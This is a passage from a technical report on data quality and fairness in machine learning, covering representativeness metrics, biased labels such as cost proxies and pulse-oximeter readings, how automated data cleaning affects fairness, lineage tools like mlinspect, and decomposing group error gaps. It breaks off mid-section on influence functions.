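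Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 5259 series, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)*, has separate clauses on balance, diversity, representativeness and similarity, but they are less useful for groups of people than their headings suggest. In *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) sorted the standard's measures by whether software can calculate them. All six balance measures concern images, such as their brightness. Two diversity measures are easy to automate, but they describe the variety of labels. The representativeness ratio needs an expert's judgement, since someone has to choose the reference population. The software library that Jung and colleagues built covers 20 measures, but not representativeness.

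*The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (2024) lists variety, dataset size, granularity, coverage and the balance of labels under representativeness. Coverage requires each relevant subset to be varied and have balanced labels, so a count of each subset is not enough to assess it.

*Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) turns the measurable parts of METRIC into 60 metrics and applies some of them to 21,837 heart recordings. It measures sex balance with a Hill number, which can be read as the number of equally large groups that would be just as diverse. The Hill number was 2.00 for the full dataset, where the sexes were almost equal, and 1 / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 1.47 for a subset of 4,000 men and 1,000 women.

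The score would be the same with 4,000 women and 1,000 men, so it can't be used to tell which group is underrepresented. It is also best when the groups are equal in size. If 80% of the people with some heart condition are men, a dataset with that same proportion will score worse than one with equal numbers of men and women. Another metric gave the patients' ages a range of 298 years, because the dataset replaces the ages of its oldest patients with 300 to protect their privacy.

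There is little evidence that good scores on these measures lead to fairer models. Becker and colleagues set no thresholds and leave the effect on models to future work. Jung and colleagues added errors to data and found that scores fell along with a model's performance, but their metrics covered qualities such as accuracy and completeness, not groups. Scarone and colleagues trained models on data they had corrected to *b* = 0 and found little loss of accuracy and some gains. But they reported results for everyone together and have not yet studied how a group's *b* relates to a model's performance for that group.

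The evidence that having enough records helps is somewhat better. Besides the small COMPAS experiment, Scarone cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found that collecting more samples often made models fairer without reducing their accuracy.

Matching the reference population exactly may not even be the best aim. *Fix Representation Before Fairness* (2026) shows mathematically that wrong group proportions in training data can make fairness and accuracy appear to conflict when they don't. The obvious correction is to give records from an under-represented group more weight until the proportions are right. But if the group is small, the model then depends heavily on a few people, and chance differences between them matter more. The best weight for the group therefore lies between its share of the target population and its share of the training data:

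weight = (1 − γ) × target share + γ × training share,

where γ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the data. If a group makes up 30% of the target population and 10% of the training data, and γ is 0.25, its best weight is 25%. A score that rewarded only an exact match would favour 30%, and so the model with the larger expected error.

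## Checking labels and cleaning errors

Labels can be wrong more often for some groups than for others, even when a dataset has enough records of every group. Finding these errors requires evidence from outside the dataset.

### Labels that record the wrong thing

American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for enrolment, and doctors considered those between the 55th and 97th percentiles.

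At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated removing this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software did not use race as a feature. The bias came from its label, because the developer wanted to predict health needs but trained the model to predict medical costs. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers point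 to other barriers to care, such as transport, competing demands from work, and poor relations with doctors.

Their test is useful well beyond medicine. It compares groups at the same score on a second measure of whatever the score is meant to represent. If *R* is the score and *Y* the second measure, an unbiased score satisfies

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white].

This nearly held when *Y* was cost, but it failed badly when *Y* was illness. The second measure can have faults too. A count of chronic conditions leaves out undiagnosed ones, which is one reason to look at blood pressure and laboratory results as well. These also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

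Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
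| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Any of the three labels would have been easy to justify, but the share of Black patients was nearly twice as high with one as with another. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the label with an index of health and cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

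Asking what the figure was originally for is a provenance question that would have exposed the problem. Insurers record costs to pay bills. A cost appears only after a patient reaches a doctor and the doctor orders something, so a sick person who gets little care looks healthy. Anyone who documented this would have had a reason to ask which patients get less care.

### Instruments that work less well for some groups

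A label can also be wrong because of the device that produced it. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and melanin in darker skin can absorb some of that light. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a study of patients whose oximeters showed a reassuring 92% to 96%. The true level was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients.

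These readings also feed into other records, such as grades of sleep apnea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Clinicians grade it partly by counting the disturbances that lower blood oxygen by a set amount. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports a study of two large groups of participants. The share of disturbances that met the criterion of a 4% drop in oxygen was 21% lower for Black than for white participants in one group and 20% lower in the other. Scoring the disturbances by heart rate instead produced no comparable difference.

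If a fifth of a patient's 18 disturbances an hour went uncounted, the score would drop to about 14, just below the usual threshold of 15 for moderate apnea. A model trained on such grades would underestimate how ill some Black patients are. Among Black participants, the heart-rate score was associated with later heart trouble or death, but the oxygen-based scores had no significant association. This suggests that the oxygen criterion was missing real illness, though the study doesn't prove that the oximeter caused the whole difference.

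The question here is whom the maker calibrated and tested the device on. *Equity-Driven Sensing System for Measuring Skin Tone–Calibrated Peripheral Blood Oxygen Saturation (OptoBeat)* suggests that makers may have tuned oximeters to lighter skin because darker-skinned people were systematically absent from calibration. For years the FDA recommended that approval studies include just two darkly pigmented people or 15% of participants, whichever was more. According to *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, it did not ask for studies large enough to detect a difference between groups.

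*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* traces reports of racial differences in pulse oximeter accuracy back to 1990. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance, proposes new testing recommendations, partly because skin pigmentation can affect accuracy. Better devices will not correct the readings already in hospital databases, so a team that trains a model on those readings should record which device took each one.

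### Why enforcing fairness on bad labels can backfire

Researchers call wrong labels "label noise", and the noise is group-dependent if the error rates differ between groups. A team that finds a disparity may retrain its model under a constraint, such as equal recall for every group. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) shows that this can do harm when the noise is group-dependent, although it can help when the labels are equally noisy for every group.

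Suppose managers rate 200 women and 200 men, and half of each group are truly suitable for a job. The managers rate the women correctly but call 50 unsuitable men suitable. A model then recommends 80% of the suitable people and 20% of the unsuitable people in each group.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Truly suitable | 100 | 100 |
| Rated suitable | 100 | 150 |
| Rated suitable and recommended | 80 | 80 + 10 = 90 |
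| Recall, measured against the ratings | 80% | 60% |

The model appears to be biased against men. In general, if the errors are random within each group,

measured recall = q × true recall + (1 − q) × false positive rate,

where *q* is the share of recorded positives that are genuine, and the false positive rate is the share of true negatives that the model wrongly accepts. For the men, *q* is 100/150, which gives 60%.

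Suppose the employer lowers the cut-off for men until their measured recall also reaches 80%. That could mean recommending 95% of the suitable men and 50% of the unsuitable ones. The employer would then recommend 145 men and 100 women from equally able groups, and the men would gain a second advantage from the managers' favouritism.

If the employer must use one cut-off for everyone, both sexes have the same true recall and the same false positive rate. Their measured recalls can then match only if the true recall equals the false positive rate. Such a model is useless because it recommends unsuitable people at the same rate as suitable ones. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for two identical groups, one with clean labels and the other with random errors in both directions.

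The researchers also ran a test on the Adult census data, flipping 30% of the women's labels and leaving the men's unchanged. Constraining the model to have equal recall for women and men narrowed the recall gap from 4.7 percentage points to 1.8. But accuracy fell from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men, whose labels were correct. The false positive rate for men rose from 47% to 84%. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, the experiment demonstrates that this harm can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

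The direction of the errors affects which measurements are wrong. If the managers had instead randomly rated some suitable women as unsuitable, every woman rated suitable would still have been suitable, and measured recall would have been correct, but measured precision would have been too low.

Wang and colleagues propose using each group's error rates to correct the training itself. Let L(+) be the penalty a prediction would get if the person were truly suitable, and L(−) the penalty if not. In the example, a man rated suitable gets the penalty L(+), and a man rated unsuitable gets 2L(−) − L(+). Since an unsuitable man is equally likely to get either rating, his average penalty is L(−), which is the correct penalty for him.

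The formula for the size of the hidden disparity is less convincing. It assumes that among people with the same recorded label, the model's predictions are unrelated to the truth. That assumption fails in the example, where the model recommends 80% of the men rated suitable who really are, but only 20% of those who are not. It is safer to have someone recheck a random sample of labels in each group, without seeing the originals, and to calculate the error rates from that. Constraining recall before these rates are known is risky.

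### What automated cleaning did to fairness

Rechecking labels is slow, and companies that retrain models every night rely on software to find and repair errors. Guha and colleagues published a study of these automated repairs in 2023 and extended it in 2024. Fairness researchers had often deleted incomplete records or inserted artificial errors. Guha's team used the errors already present in five public datasets: Adult, a newer census file covering 378,817 people in California, two credit files covering 150,000 and 1,000 people, and a heart disease file covering 70,000 people.

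| Error | How they detected it | How they repaired it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing value | An empty cell | For numbers, the column's mean, median or commonest value; for categories, the commonest value or a constant marker |
| Outlier | Three alternatives: over 3 standard deviations from the mean; over 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of values; an "isolation forest", which picks out unusual records | The column's mean, median or commonest value |
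| Label error | Cleanlab, software that estimates which labels are probably wrong | Flipping the label |

They combined each repair with three types of model and trained 100 models for every configuration on 20 random splits of the data, for a total of 26,400 models. They then compared repaired with unrepaired data and counted a change only if it was statistically significant.

The excess of missing values in disadvantaged groups, mentioned earlier, appeared in four of six single-attribute comparisons and two of three intersectional ones. The results for outliers varied with the detector, and Cleanlab mostly flagged more labels as likely errors in the privileged group. However, the true values in these datasets are unknown, so only the missing values are certain to be errors. Guha and colleagues suspect that the outlier and label-error detectors mainly catch the kinds of error that affect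 the majority. Cleanlab would also have trouble detecting the managers' errors in the earlier example if they consistently overrated men, because consistent errors are hard to distinguish from a real pattern in the data.

In the next table, from the extended study, each cell gives the percentage of configurations in which the repair worsened fairness, then the percentage in which it improved fairness.

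| Repair | Groups | Configurations | Equal opportunity: worse / better | Predictive parity: worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Single attribute | 108 | 37.0 / 14.8 | 22.2 / 30.6 |
| Missing values | Intersectional | 54 | 22.2 / 27.8 | 5.6 / 51.9 |
| Outliers | Single attribute | 189 | 48.7 / 3.7 | 23.8 / 14.8 |
| Outliers | Intersectional | 108 | 33.3 / 0.9 | 16.7 / 21.3 |
| Label errors | Single attribute | 21 | 4.8 / 81.0 | 47.6 / 33.3 |
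| Label errors | Intersectional | 12 | 0 / 100 | 66.7 / 33.3 |

Across the single-attribute rows combined, cleaning worsened fairness in 212 of 636 configurations (33%), improved it in 108 (17%), and made no significant difference in the rest. In the 2023 version, it worsened fairness in 22% and improved it in 12%. The published 2024 version adds demographic parity as a metric. Filling in missing values worsened demographic parity in 36.1% of single-attribute configurations and improved it in 24.1%, while flipping labels worsened it more than three-quarters of the time.

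The overall result combines repairs with very different effects. There is little reason to replace outliers, since doing so also reduced accuracy in nearly half of the single-attribute configurations. Filling in missing values appears harmful for single attributes but helpful for intersectional groups on both measures in the table. However, the intersectional comparison excludes some groups. For example, it compares white men with Black women but leaves out white women and Black men.

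The detailed results changed more between the 2023 and 2024 versions than the main finding did. In 2023, repairing labels never reduced accuracy, but it worsened fairness in 14 configurations and improved it in 10. In 2024, it reduced accuracy in 24% of configurations, and the same two fairness measures worsened in 11 and improved in 24. The 2024 version changed some age groups. It also reports a bug in the benchmark software that could attach results to the wrong cleaning method. Guha and colleagues fixed the bug and ran everything twice, so the 2024 figures are probably better.

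Three features of the design limit what can be concluded from the percentages. Most models cannot handle empty cells, so the researchers created the "unrepaired" data for missing values by deleting incomplete training records. The result therefore compares filling gaps with deleting incomplete records, and does not show that leaving gaps alone is safe. The tables also give the number of significant changes but not their size, and some may be too small to matter. Finally, the researchers rightly left the test labels alone to keep results comparable, so models trained on repaired labels were tested against labels that still contained the suspected errors.

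### How the commonest value erases a minority

Filling missing categorical values with a constant marker such as "unknown" improved fairness in 35 cases, compared with 18 for the other method.

A clinic has 1,000 patients: 900 speak English at home and 100 speak Polish. One in ten English speakers misses a follow-up appointment, compared with three in ten Polish speakers, who often cannot read the reminder. Reception staff recorded the language of 850 English speakers but only 40 Polish speakers, leaving 110 blanks.

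| Repair | Language in the file | Patients | Missed a follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest value | English | 960 | 108 (11%) |
| | Polish | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Marker | English | 850 | 85 (10%) |
| | Polish | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| | Unknown | 110 | 23 (21%) |

Polish speakers are 10% of the patients, but only 4% of the file once the blanks are filled with "English". If the clinic then phones everyone whose predicted risk is above 15%, it reaches 40 of the 100 Polish speakers and misses the other 60, whom the model treats as English speakers with a risk of 11%. With the marker, it phones all 100, but also 50 English speakers, only five of whom would have missed their appointment.

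Deleting the incomplete records would not solve this, because the training file would lose the same 60 Polish speakers and the clinic would still need a prediction for the next patient whose record has a blank.

The marker works because the blanks carry information. In the Californian census file, for example, a missing occupation usually means that the question did not apply, as with people under 18. But a lender's model might learn that applicants with blanks default more often, and so penalise a group whose details staff failed to record. And if the clinic's receptionists start asking everyone about language, "unknown" will mean something different and the model's estimate for it will be wrong.

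### Choosing a repair

Guha and colleagues also found that at least one repair avoided making fairness worse in 53 of 60 cases, where each case is a combination of dataset, sensitive attribute, type of error and fairness measure. At least one repair improved fairness in 30 cases, but only 17 had a repair that improved both fairness and accuracy. No repair was best in every case, so a team has to compare candidates on its own data.

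1. Find out why the values are missing or odd. Ask the people who collected them whether a blank means "not applicable", "refused" or "nobody asked", and count each kind by group.
2. Before seeing any results, choose the groups, including intersectional ones, and at least two fairness measures that reflect different interests, such as recall and precision in lending. Decide how large a loss on either would rule a repair out.
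3. Set aside test records and have someone check their labels against an independent source. Apply the same treatment of missing features to these records as the live system will use, but do not let the cleaning software change their labels.
4. List the candidates. Include doing nothing where the model allows it, deleting incomplete records, a marker, and going back to the source. Phoning the clinic's 110 patients is the only one of these that adds information.
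5. Train a model on each version over several random splits. For each group, keep the counts of true and false positives and negatives.
6. Reject any repair that crosses a limit from step 2, and check the best of the rest on fresh records. With a dozen candidates, one may look good by luck.

Sometimes every candidate repair improves one measure and worsens another, as often happened with label repair. More cleaning will not resolve this, so the team has to decide whose errors matter more and record its reason, along with the results of the repairs it rejected. If the measures depend on unchecked labels, the team should check a sample of them before deciding.

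## Tracing records through data preparation

A repair is usually one step in a pipeline, the sequence of joins, filters, repairs and encodings that turns raw data into training data. Any of these steps can change which people are in the data. A join, for example, keeps only the people who appear in both files. Stoyanovich's course reader *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle* gives the example of joining patients' details to their clinical records, which may drop more young people because fewer of them have such records. Lineage can show which step changed the data, but only if it is detailed enough.

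### Coarse and record-level lineage

Coarse lineage records which files and code version produced a dataset. Record-level lineage records which source rows produced each row of the training data, and some systems trace individual values. Suppose a lender joins 10,000 applications to a credit bureau's file and gets 9,000 rows. Coarse lineage identifies the two files and the script, while record-level lineage also identifies the 1,000 missing applicants, so the lender can look up their ages.

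| Question | Coarse lineage | Record-level lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Which models learned from a batch of ratings that proved unfair? | Yes | Yes, but coarse lineage is enough |
| Did a program fill in blanks before training? | Yes | Yes, and which ones, if it traces values |
| At which step did the share of women fall? | Only if someone counted women at each step | Yes, if any source file records sex |
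| Did everyone in the training data consent? | No | Yes, if a source file records consent |
| Were the original ratings fair? | No | No |

### How mlinspect traces rows

The best-documented tool for checking group proportions in this way is mlinspect, a free library for the programming language Python. Grafberger, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *mlinspect*, demonstrate it on ordinary code written with pandas, which handles tables, and scikit-learn, which prepares data and trains models. Data scientists don't have to change their code to use it. They choose the checks and the sensitive attributes, and mlinspect then works as follows:

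1. It replaces the pandas and scikit-learn functions it recognises with versions that do the same job and also report to mlinspect.
2. As the code runs, it builds a graph in which each node is an operation, such as a join or a filter, and each link shows where data passes from one operation to the next.
3. It attaches an annotation to each row, such as an identifier or an age group, and passes it through every operation. When a join combines two rows, the new row carries both identifiers.
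4. It calculates each group's share of the rows before and after each operation.
5. If a share has fallen by more than a set limit, it warns the user and highlights the line of code responsible.

The published example has four people. Two are aged 60 and live in postcode 123. The other two are aged 20, and one of them lives in postcode 456. A filter keeps only postcode 123, so three people remain, and the age split changes from 50/50 to 66/33 even though the filter never mentions age. The relative change for the younger group is

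(share after − share before) / share before = (1/3 − 1/2) / (1/2) = −0.33.

A longer 2022 paper on mlinspect, which Stoyanovich reprints, sets the limit at −0.3 in an example with the same proportions. With that limit, this filter would trigger a warning.

### The healthcare pipeline

Grafberger and colleagues' main demonstration is a pipeline that predicts which patients are at risk of serious complications. The hospital must ensure that the pipeline misses the same share of high-risk patients in every combination of age group and race. The table lists six possible problems and how mlinspect deals with each.

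| Step | Possible problem | What mlinspect does |
|---|---|---|
| Join patients to their medical histories | Some groups have more patients with no matching history | Compares shares before and after |
| Drop the age-group column | Later changes in the age mix become hard to see | Keeps each patient's age group as an annotation |
| Keep only selected counties | Counties differ in age and race | Compares shares before and after |
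| Fill blanks with the commonest value | Patients of unknown race join the majority | Compares shares before and after |
| Use race as a feature | This may be illegal | Searches the features for prohibited names |
| Turn surnames into word embeddings | Rare non-Western names may have none | Counts the empty results |

The search for prohibited features looks only at column names, so a postcode that closely tracks race would pass.

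In the demonstration data, county is correlated with race, and the county filter changes the racial mix enough to trigger a warning. The user can click on the filter in the graph, compare the racial mix before and after, add another county to the list and run the check again. Grafberger and colleagues present this as fixing the bug, but that depends on why the filter was there. If the hospital treats patients from all the counties, the filter was a mistake. If it serves only the original ones, the warning was a false alarm, and adding a county makes the training data less like the hospital's patients.

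### Recovering a group after its column has gone

A team may drop race or age early so that the model cannot use it, but the team still needs the attribute to check later steps. The tool mlinspect keeps each row's group attached to it as an annotation. In *Blue Elephants Inspecting Pandas*, Schüle, Scalerandi and colleagues rewrote mlinspect's checks as database queries. Their version keeps only a row identifier and uses it to look up the group in the original table.

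They illustrate this with six invented patients. The pipeline has already dropped the age column when a county filter removes two of them.

| Group | Before | After | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | −8 | −25% |
| Race 2 | 3 of 6 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 | 0% |
| Race 3 | 1 of 6 (17%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | +8 | +50% |
| Age group 1 | 3 of 6 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | −25 | −50% |
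| Age group 2 | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | +25 | +50% |

The largest shift is in age, which is no longer in the table.

For a European bank that collects ethnicity under Article 4a of the AI Act, looking groups up by identifier seems better than annotating each record. An annotation would carry special-category data through every step of the pipeline. With identifiers, ethnicity can stay in its separate file, and only the few authorised analysts need to match it to the records.

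### Which change to measure

Schüle and colleagues use a limit of 25 percentage points in either direction, whereas mlinspect's limit applies to relative falls. In this example, their limit flags both age groups, while mlinspect's flags only the fall in age group 1. The two limits can give very different results for small groups. If a filter removes every member of a group that makes up 2% of the data, the group's share changes by only two percentage points, but the relative change is −100%.

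Schüle and colleagues saw a similar effect on a smaller scale when they ran a pipeline on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The Native American share fell from 0.28% to 0.19%. This is a drop of less than 0.1 percentage points, but a relative fall of 33%, enough to cross mlinspect's example limit. The published shares are consistent with a fall from 14 of 5,049 people to 8 of 4,317.

The same figures suggest a problem that neither limit would catch. The pipeline removed 21% of Hispanic defendants (from 452 to 357), compared with 14% of all defendants, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Yet their share of the data fell only from 9.0% to 8.3%, a relative change of −8%. Each group's removal rate is therefore worth calculating as well as its share, and mlinspect has a separate check for this.

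Checking each operation separately can also miss small changes that add up. Grafberger (2024) acknowledges in *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* that mlinspect screens operations one at a time. If each of four filters cuts a group's share by a tenth, a group that started at 20% ends at 13%. Its share falls by 34% in total, but no single step comes near the limit. Comparing the first table with the last would catch this.

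### What mlinspect misses, and what it costs

mlinspect leaves any operation it doesn't recognise out of the graph. A run could therefore finish without warnings even though mlinspect never checked the step that introduced the bias, so someone should compare the graph with the code. mlinspect also treats the result of an aggregation, such as an average for each age group, as a new data source, which breaks the link to the individual patients behind the average.

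The checks add time in proportion to the number of rows. In tests on a million rows, operations took between 1.08 and 4.3 times as long with an optimised version of the checks as without them. The standard version added about ten times as much time as the optimised one, which was not yet in the public release. Schüle and colleagues' database version ran the checks on a million rows between 5 and almost 100 times faster than the original with PostgreSQL, a common free database. It brought little benefit below about 10,000 rows.

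Replacing library functions is also fragile because the libraries keep changing. Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao (2025), in *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines*, report that they could not run mlinspect with Python 3.13.2.

### Inferring lineage by comparing tables

Another approach compares the table before and after each step, without looking at the code. *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-Grained Provenance* (Chapman, Lauro and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that does this for individual values. If the new table has fewer rows, the tool records a filter. If it has fewer blanks, the tool records that the step filled some in. If one step adds columns and the next removes one, the tool infers that the new columns came from the old one. This happens when a program replaces "marital status" with a separate yes-or-no column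 for each status.

Comparing the data before and after each operation lets the tool handle new kinds of operations. A team could also use it to find which applicants are recorded as male only because a program filled in a blank. But a comparison shows what changed and not always why. If a data scientist's own function changes a value, the tool can't identify which inputs the function used, so it treats all of them as used. It also treats every filled blank as derived from other values in the same column, which is wrong for methods that predict a missing income from age and occupation.

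Recording every value takes a lot of space. One step in a census pipeline added 90 columns to 32,561 records, creating 2.9 million more values to trace. Belhajjame and colleagues saved space by recording links between rows, along with a short note of which columns each step used or kept. They can work out most links between values from this information when needed.

Their index is a tensor, a grid of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. A 1 means that an output row came from an input row. For the postcode filter above, the grid would be:

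| | Input 1 (aged 60) | Input 2 (aged 60) | Input 3 (aged 20) | Input 4 (aged 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The column of zeros under input 3 identifies the person the filter removed. The grid can also recover group membership. If *g* = (0, 0, 1, 1) marks the people aged 20, multiplying the grid *T* by *g* gives

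*T g* = (0, 0, 1),

so one of the three remaining people is aged 20. For a series of such steps, multiplying their grids together links the final table directly to the first. A join needs a third dimension because each output row has two sources. Nearly all the cells are zeros, so the index stores only the positions of the ones.

Both teams tested their tools on the same three pipelines, though on different computers.

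| | German credit | COMPAS | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input records | 1,000 | 7,214 | 32,561 |
| Capture time reported by Chapman and colleagues | 1.8 s | 1.4 s | 28 s |
| Storage reported by Chapman and colleagues | 20 MB | 71 MB | 1.04 GB |
| Memory for Chapman and colleagues' tool, measured by Belhajjame and colleagues | 187 MB | 219 MB | 4.01 GB |
| Memory for the tensor index | 0.36 MB | 3.52 MB | 10.44 MB |

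The tensor index took less than two seconds to build for each pipeline, and queries on it took milliseconds. It was 20 to 100 times smaller even when compared with the lower storage figures that Chapman and colleagues reported themselves.

Joins take the most space to trace. For one join of two tables with more than a million rows each, Chapman and colleagues' tool needed 3.04 GB. Belhajjame and colleagues report the size of their own index as 29 MB in the text and 6.5 MB in a table, both small fractions of that. At these sizes, storage is no longer a good reason for a bank or hospital to avoid record-level lineage for ordinary tables.

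### Connecting files, code and models

Most organisations start with coarse lineage, and three kinds of tool share the work. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe how they fit together:

- **OpenLineage**, an open standard, defines a common format for messages about data processing. A job is a named process, and each time it runs, it reports which datasets it read and wrote. Extra blocks of information, called facets, can describe the columns or the data's quality.
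- **Experiment trackers** such as MLflow record the settings and results of each training run and keep a register of model versions.
- **Dataset versioning** tools such as DVC tie each version of the code to the exact contents of the data files it used.

The book demonstrates OpenLineage on 303 heart-disease records from the Cleveland Clinic, each with 14 fields. Six of the 4,242 cells are empty, so the data are 99.9% complete. The pipeline's four jobs load the file, check it, fill each blank with the most common value in its column, and check the file again. Each job sends a message when it starts and another when it finishes, with the row count and the number of blanks per column in the data it read.

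After the repair, completeness is 100%, although the repair added no new information about those patients. Someone who received only the repaired file would see a perfect score, but the lineage graph shows that the file came from an earlier one through a job called "impute", so a user can tell that some of the values are guesses. The book marks accuracy and consistency as "not assessable" because checking them would require the clinic's own records or a second source.

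The messages do not identify the six cells or give patient counts by sex or age. A team could add those counts as another facet. It could find the cells by comparing the two versions of the file, if it kept both.

With an experiment tracker and a versioning tool, many teams may be able to produce record-level lineage on demand. The tracker identifies the training run, and the versioning tool restores its data and code. The team can then rerun the pipeline under mlinspect or a similar tool. This works only if the rerun reproduces the original, so the team must also save the software versions and any random numbers the code used, for example to split the data.

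### Reading the results

It is sometimes correct for a step to change a group's share of the data. A team building a model to detect prostate cancer should remove women from a hospital's records, although mlinspect would warn about the change. The team can record its reason and keep the step. If a team isn't sure whether a step does harm, it can measure the effect on the model. Grafberger describes a companion library, mlwhatif, which runs variations of a pipeline, such as one with a different filter, and compares their accuracy or fairness.

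A filter can introduce bias even if it leaves each group's share of the data unchanged. Suppose a lender has records of 500 men and 500 women, and half of each group repaid their loans. A filter removes 100 men, 50 of whom repaid, and 100 women, all of whom repaid. The data are still half women, but the women's repayment rate has fallen from 50% to 37.5%, while the men's is still 50%. A model trained on these data would learn that women are worse risks. Counting the records for each combination of group and label before and after filtering would reveal the change.

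Counting records would not catch a badly defined label, so someone has to read the definition and judge whether it suits the purpose. The healthcare pipeline's code marks patients as high-risk if they had more than 1.2 times the average number of complications for their age group. If older patients average five complications and younger ones average one, an older patient with five is not marked high-risk, but a younger patient with two is. Even if every patient passes through the pipeline correctly, the model will still learn to overlook sick older people.

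Lineage starts only with the first file an organisation receives. If a credit bureau has already left out people with short credit histories, the lender's lineage graph will show no loss of young applicants, because they were never in the file. The lender can ask the bureau for the number of people in each group before and after its own filters. If the bureau refuses, the lender can still compare the file with its own list of applicants.

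## Finding the data behind a disparity and correcting it

Lineage can show where a pipeline dropped people's records, but a team may trace every record and still have a model that makes more mistakes for one group than for another. The team then has to work out what causes the gap. It could collect more records, record more about each person or switch to another type of model, but the wrong remedy can be expensive and leave the gap unchanged.

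### Records, features or a different model

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error rate into three parts. One part is called bias, in a statistical sense much narrower than the usual one.

| Part | Where the errors come from | What reduces them |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The recorded features don't settle the outcome, as when two applicants have identical files and only one repays | Recording more features |
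| Bias | The type of model is too simple for the pattern in a group | A more flexible model |
| Variance | The model depends on which people happened to be in the training data | More records, especially from the smaller group |

If N, B and V are the three parts, the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

The differences between groups can offset each other. If noise adds 3 points more error for women than for men, but variance adds 2 points less, the error gap is 1 point. Collecting enough records to eliminate the variance would widen the gap to 3 points, even though the model would make fewer mistakes about everyone.

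A team can estimate variance by retraining the model on random subsets of its data. Noise is hard to estimate, but it is the same for every model that uses the same features. So if two types of model trained on the same records have different gaps, the difference must come from bias or variance. To predict what more records would achieve, Chen and colleagues train on larger and larger samples and fit a curve to each group's error rate:

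error = α × n^(−β) + δ,

where *n* is the number of records and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

They tried this on the Adult census dataset with a model that did not use sex as a feature. The model missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%. But the fitted curves suggest that about 4 points of that gap would remain however many records they collected, as would a gap of about 8 points in false positive rates.

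More features might reduce the remaining disparity. Among people in executive and managerial jobs, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other jobs, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features explain male managers' pay better than female managers' pay, and that finer job categories could help. A lender with a similar result would do better to add a field for the type of managerial job than to buy more rows.

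The same kind of search can show which hospital patients to collect more data on. In a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, error rates among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Some of that range may be due to chance, because Asian patients made up only 2.2% of the data and Hispanic patients 3.4%. In a test on book ratings, a model did worse on reviews of books by women than by men. Extrapolating from fitted curves suggested that collecting more reviews of books by women could close the gap completely, but nobody collected them to check.

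Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between groups, a model can only equalise error rates without new information by making more errors than necessary for some group. This is a good reason to look for better data before forcing a model's error rates to be equal.

The method assumes that the labels are correct, and Chen and colleagues explicitly do not address biased labels. In the earlier hiring example, more ratings from the same managers would reduce the variance but make the model more consistently wrong. New features can also be misleading if organisations record them less completely for some groups. For example, a public agency might record treatment at public clinics but not at private ones, so its file would show "no treatment" when the value is actually unknown. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova,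 2024) found that this under-reporting typically made disparities worse in real data, and that standard methods for missing data typically failed to help. The paper's own methods had some success.

### Estimating the influence of each record

Sometimes the trouble lies in particular records, such as those with wrong labels. The direct way to find them is to delete one record, retrain the model, measure the disparity again and repeat. For Adult that would mean training 32,561 models. Influence functions approximate the answer from a single trained model:

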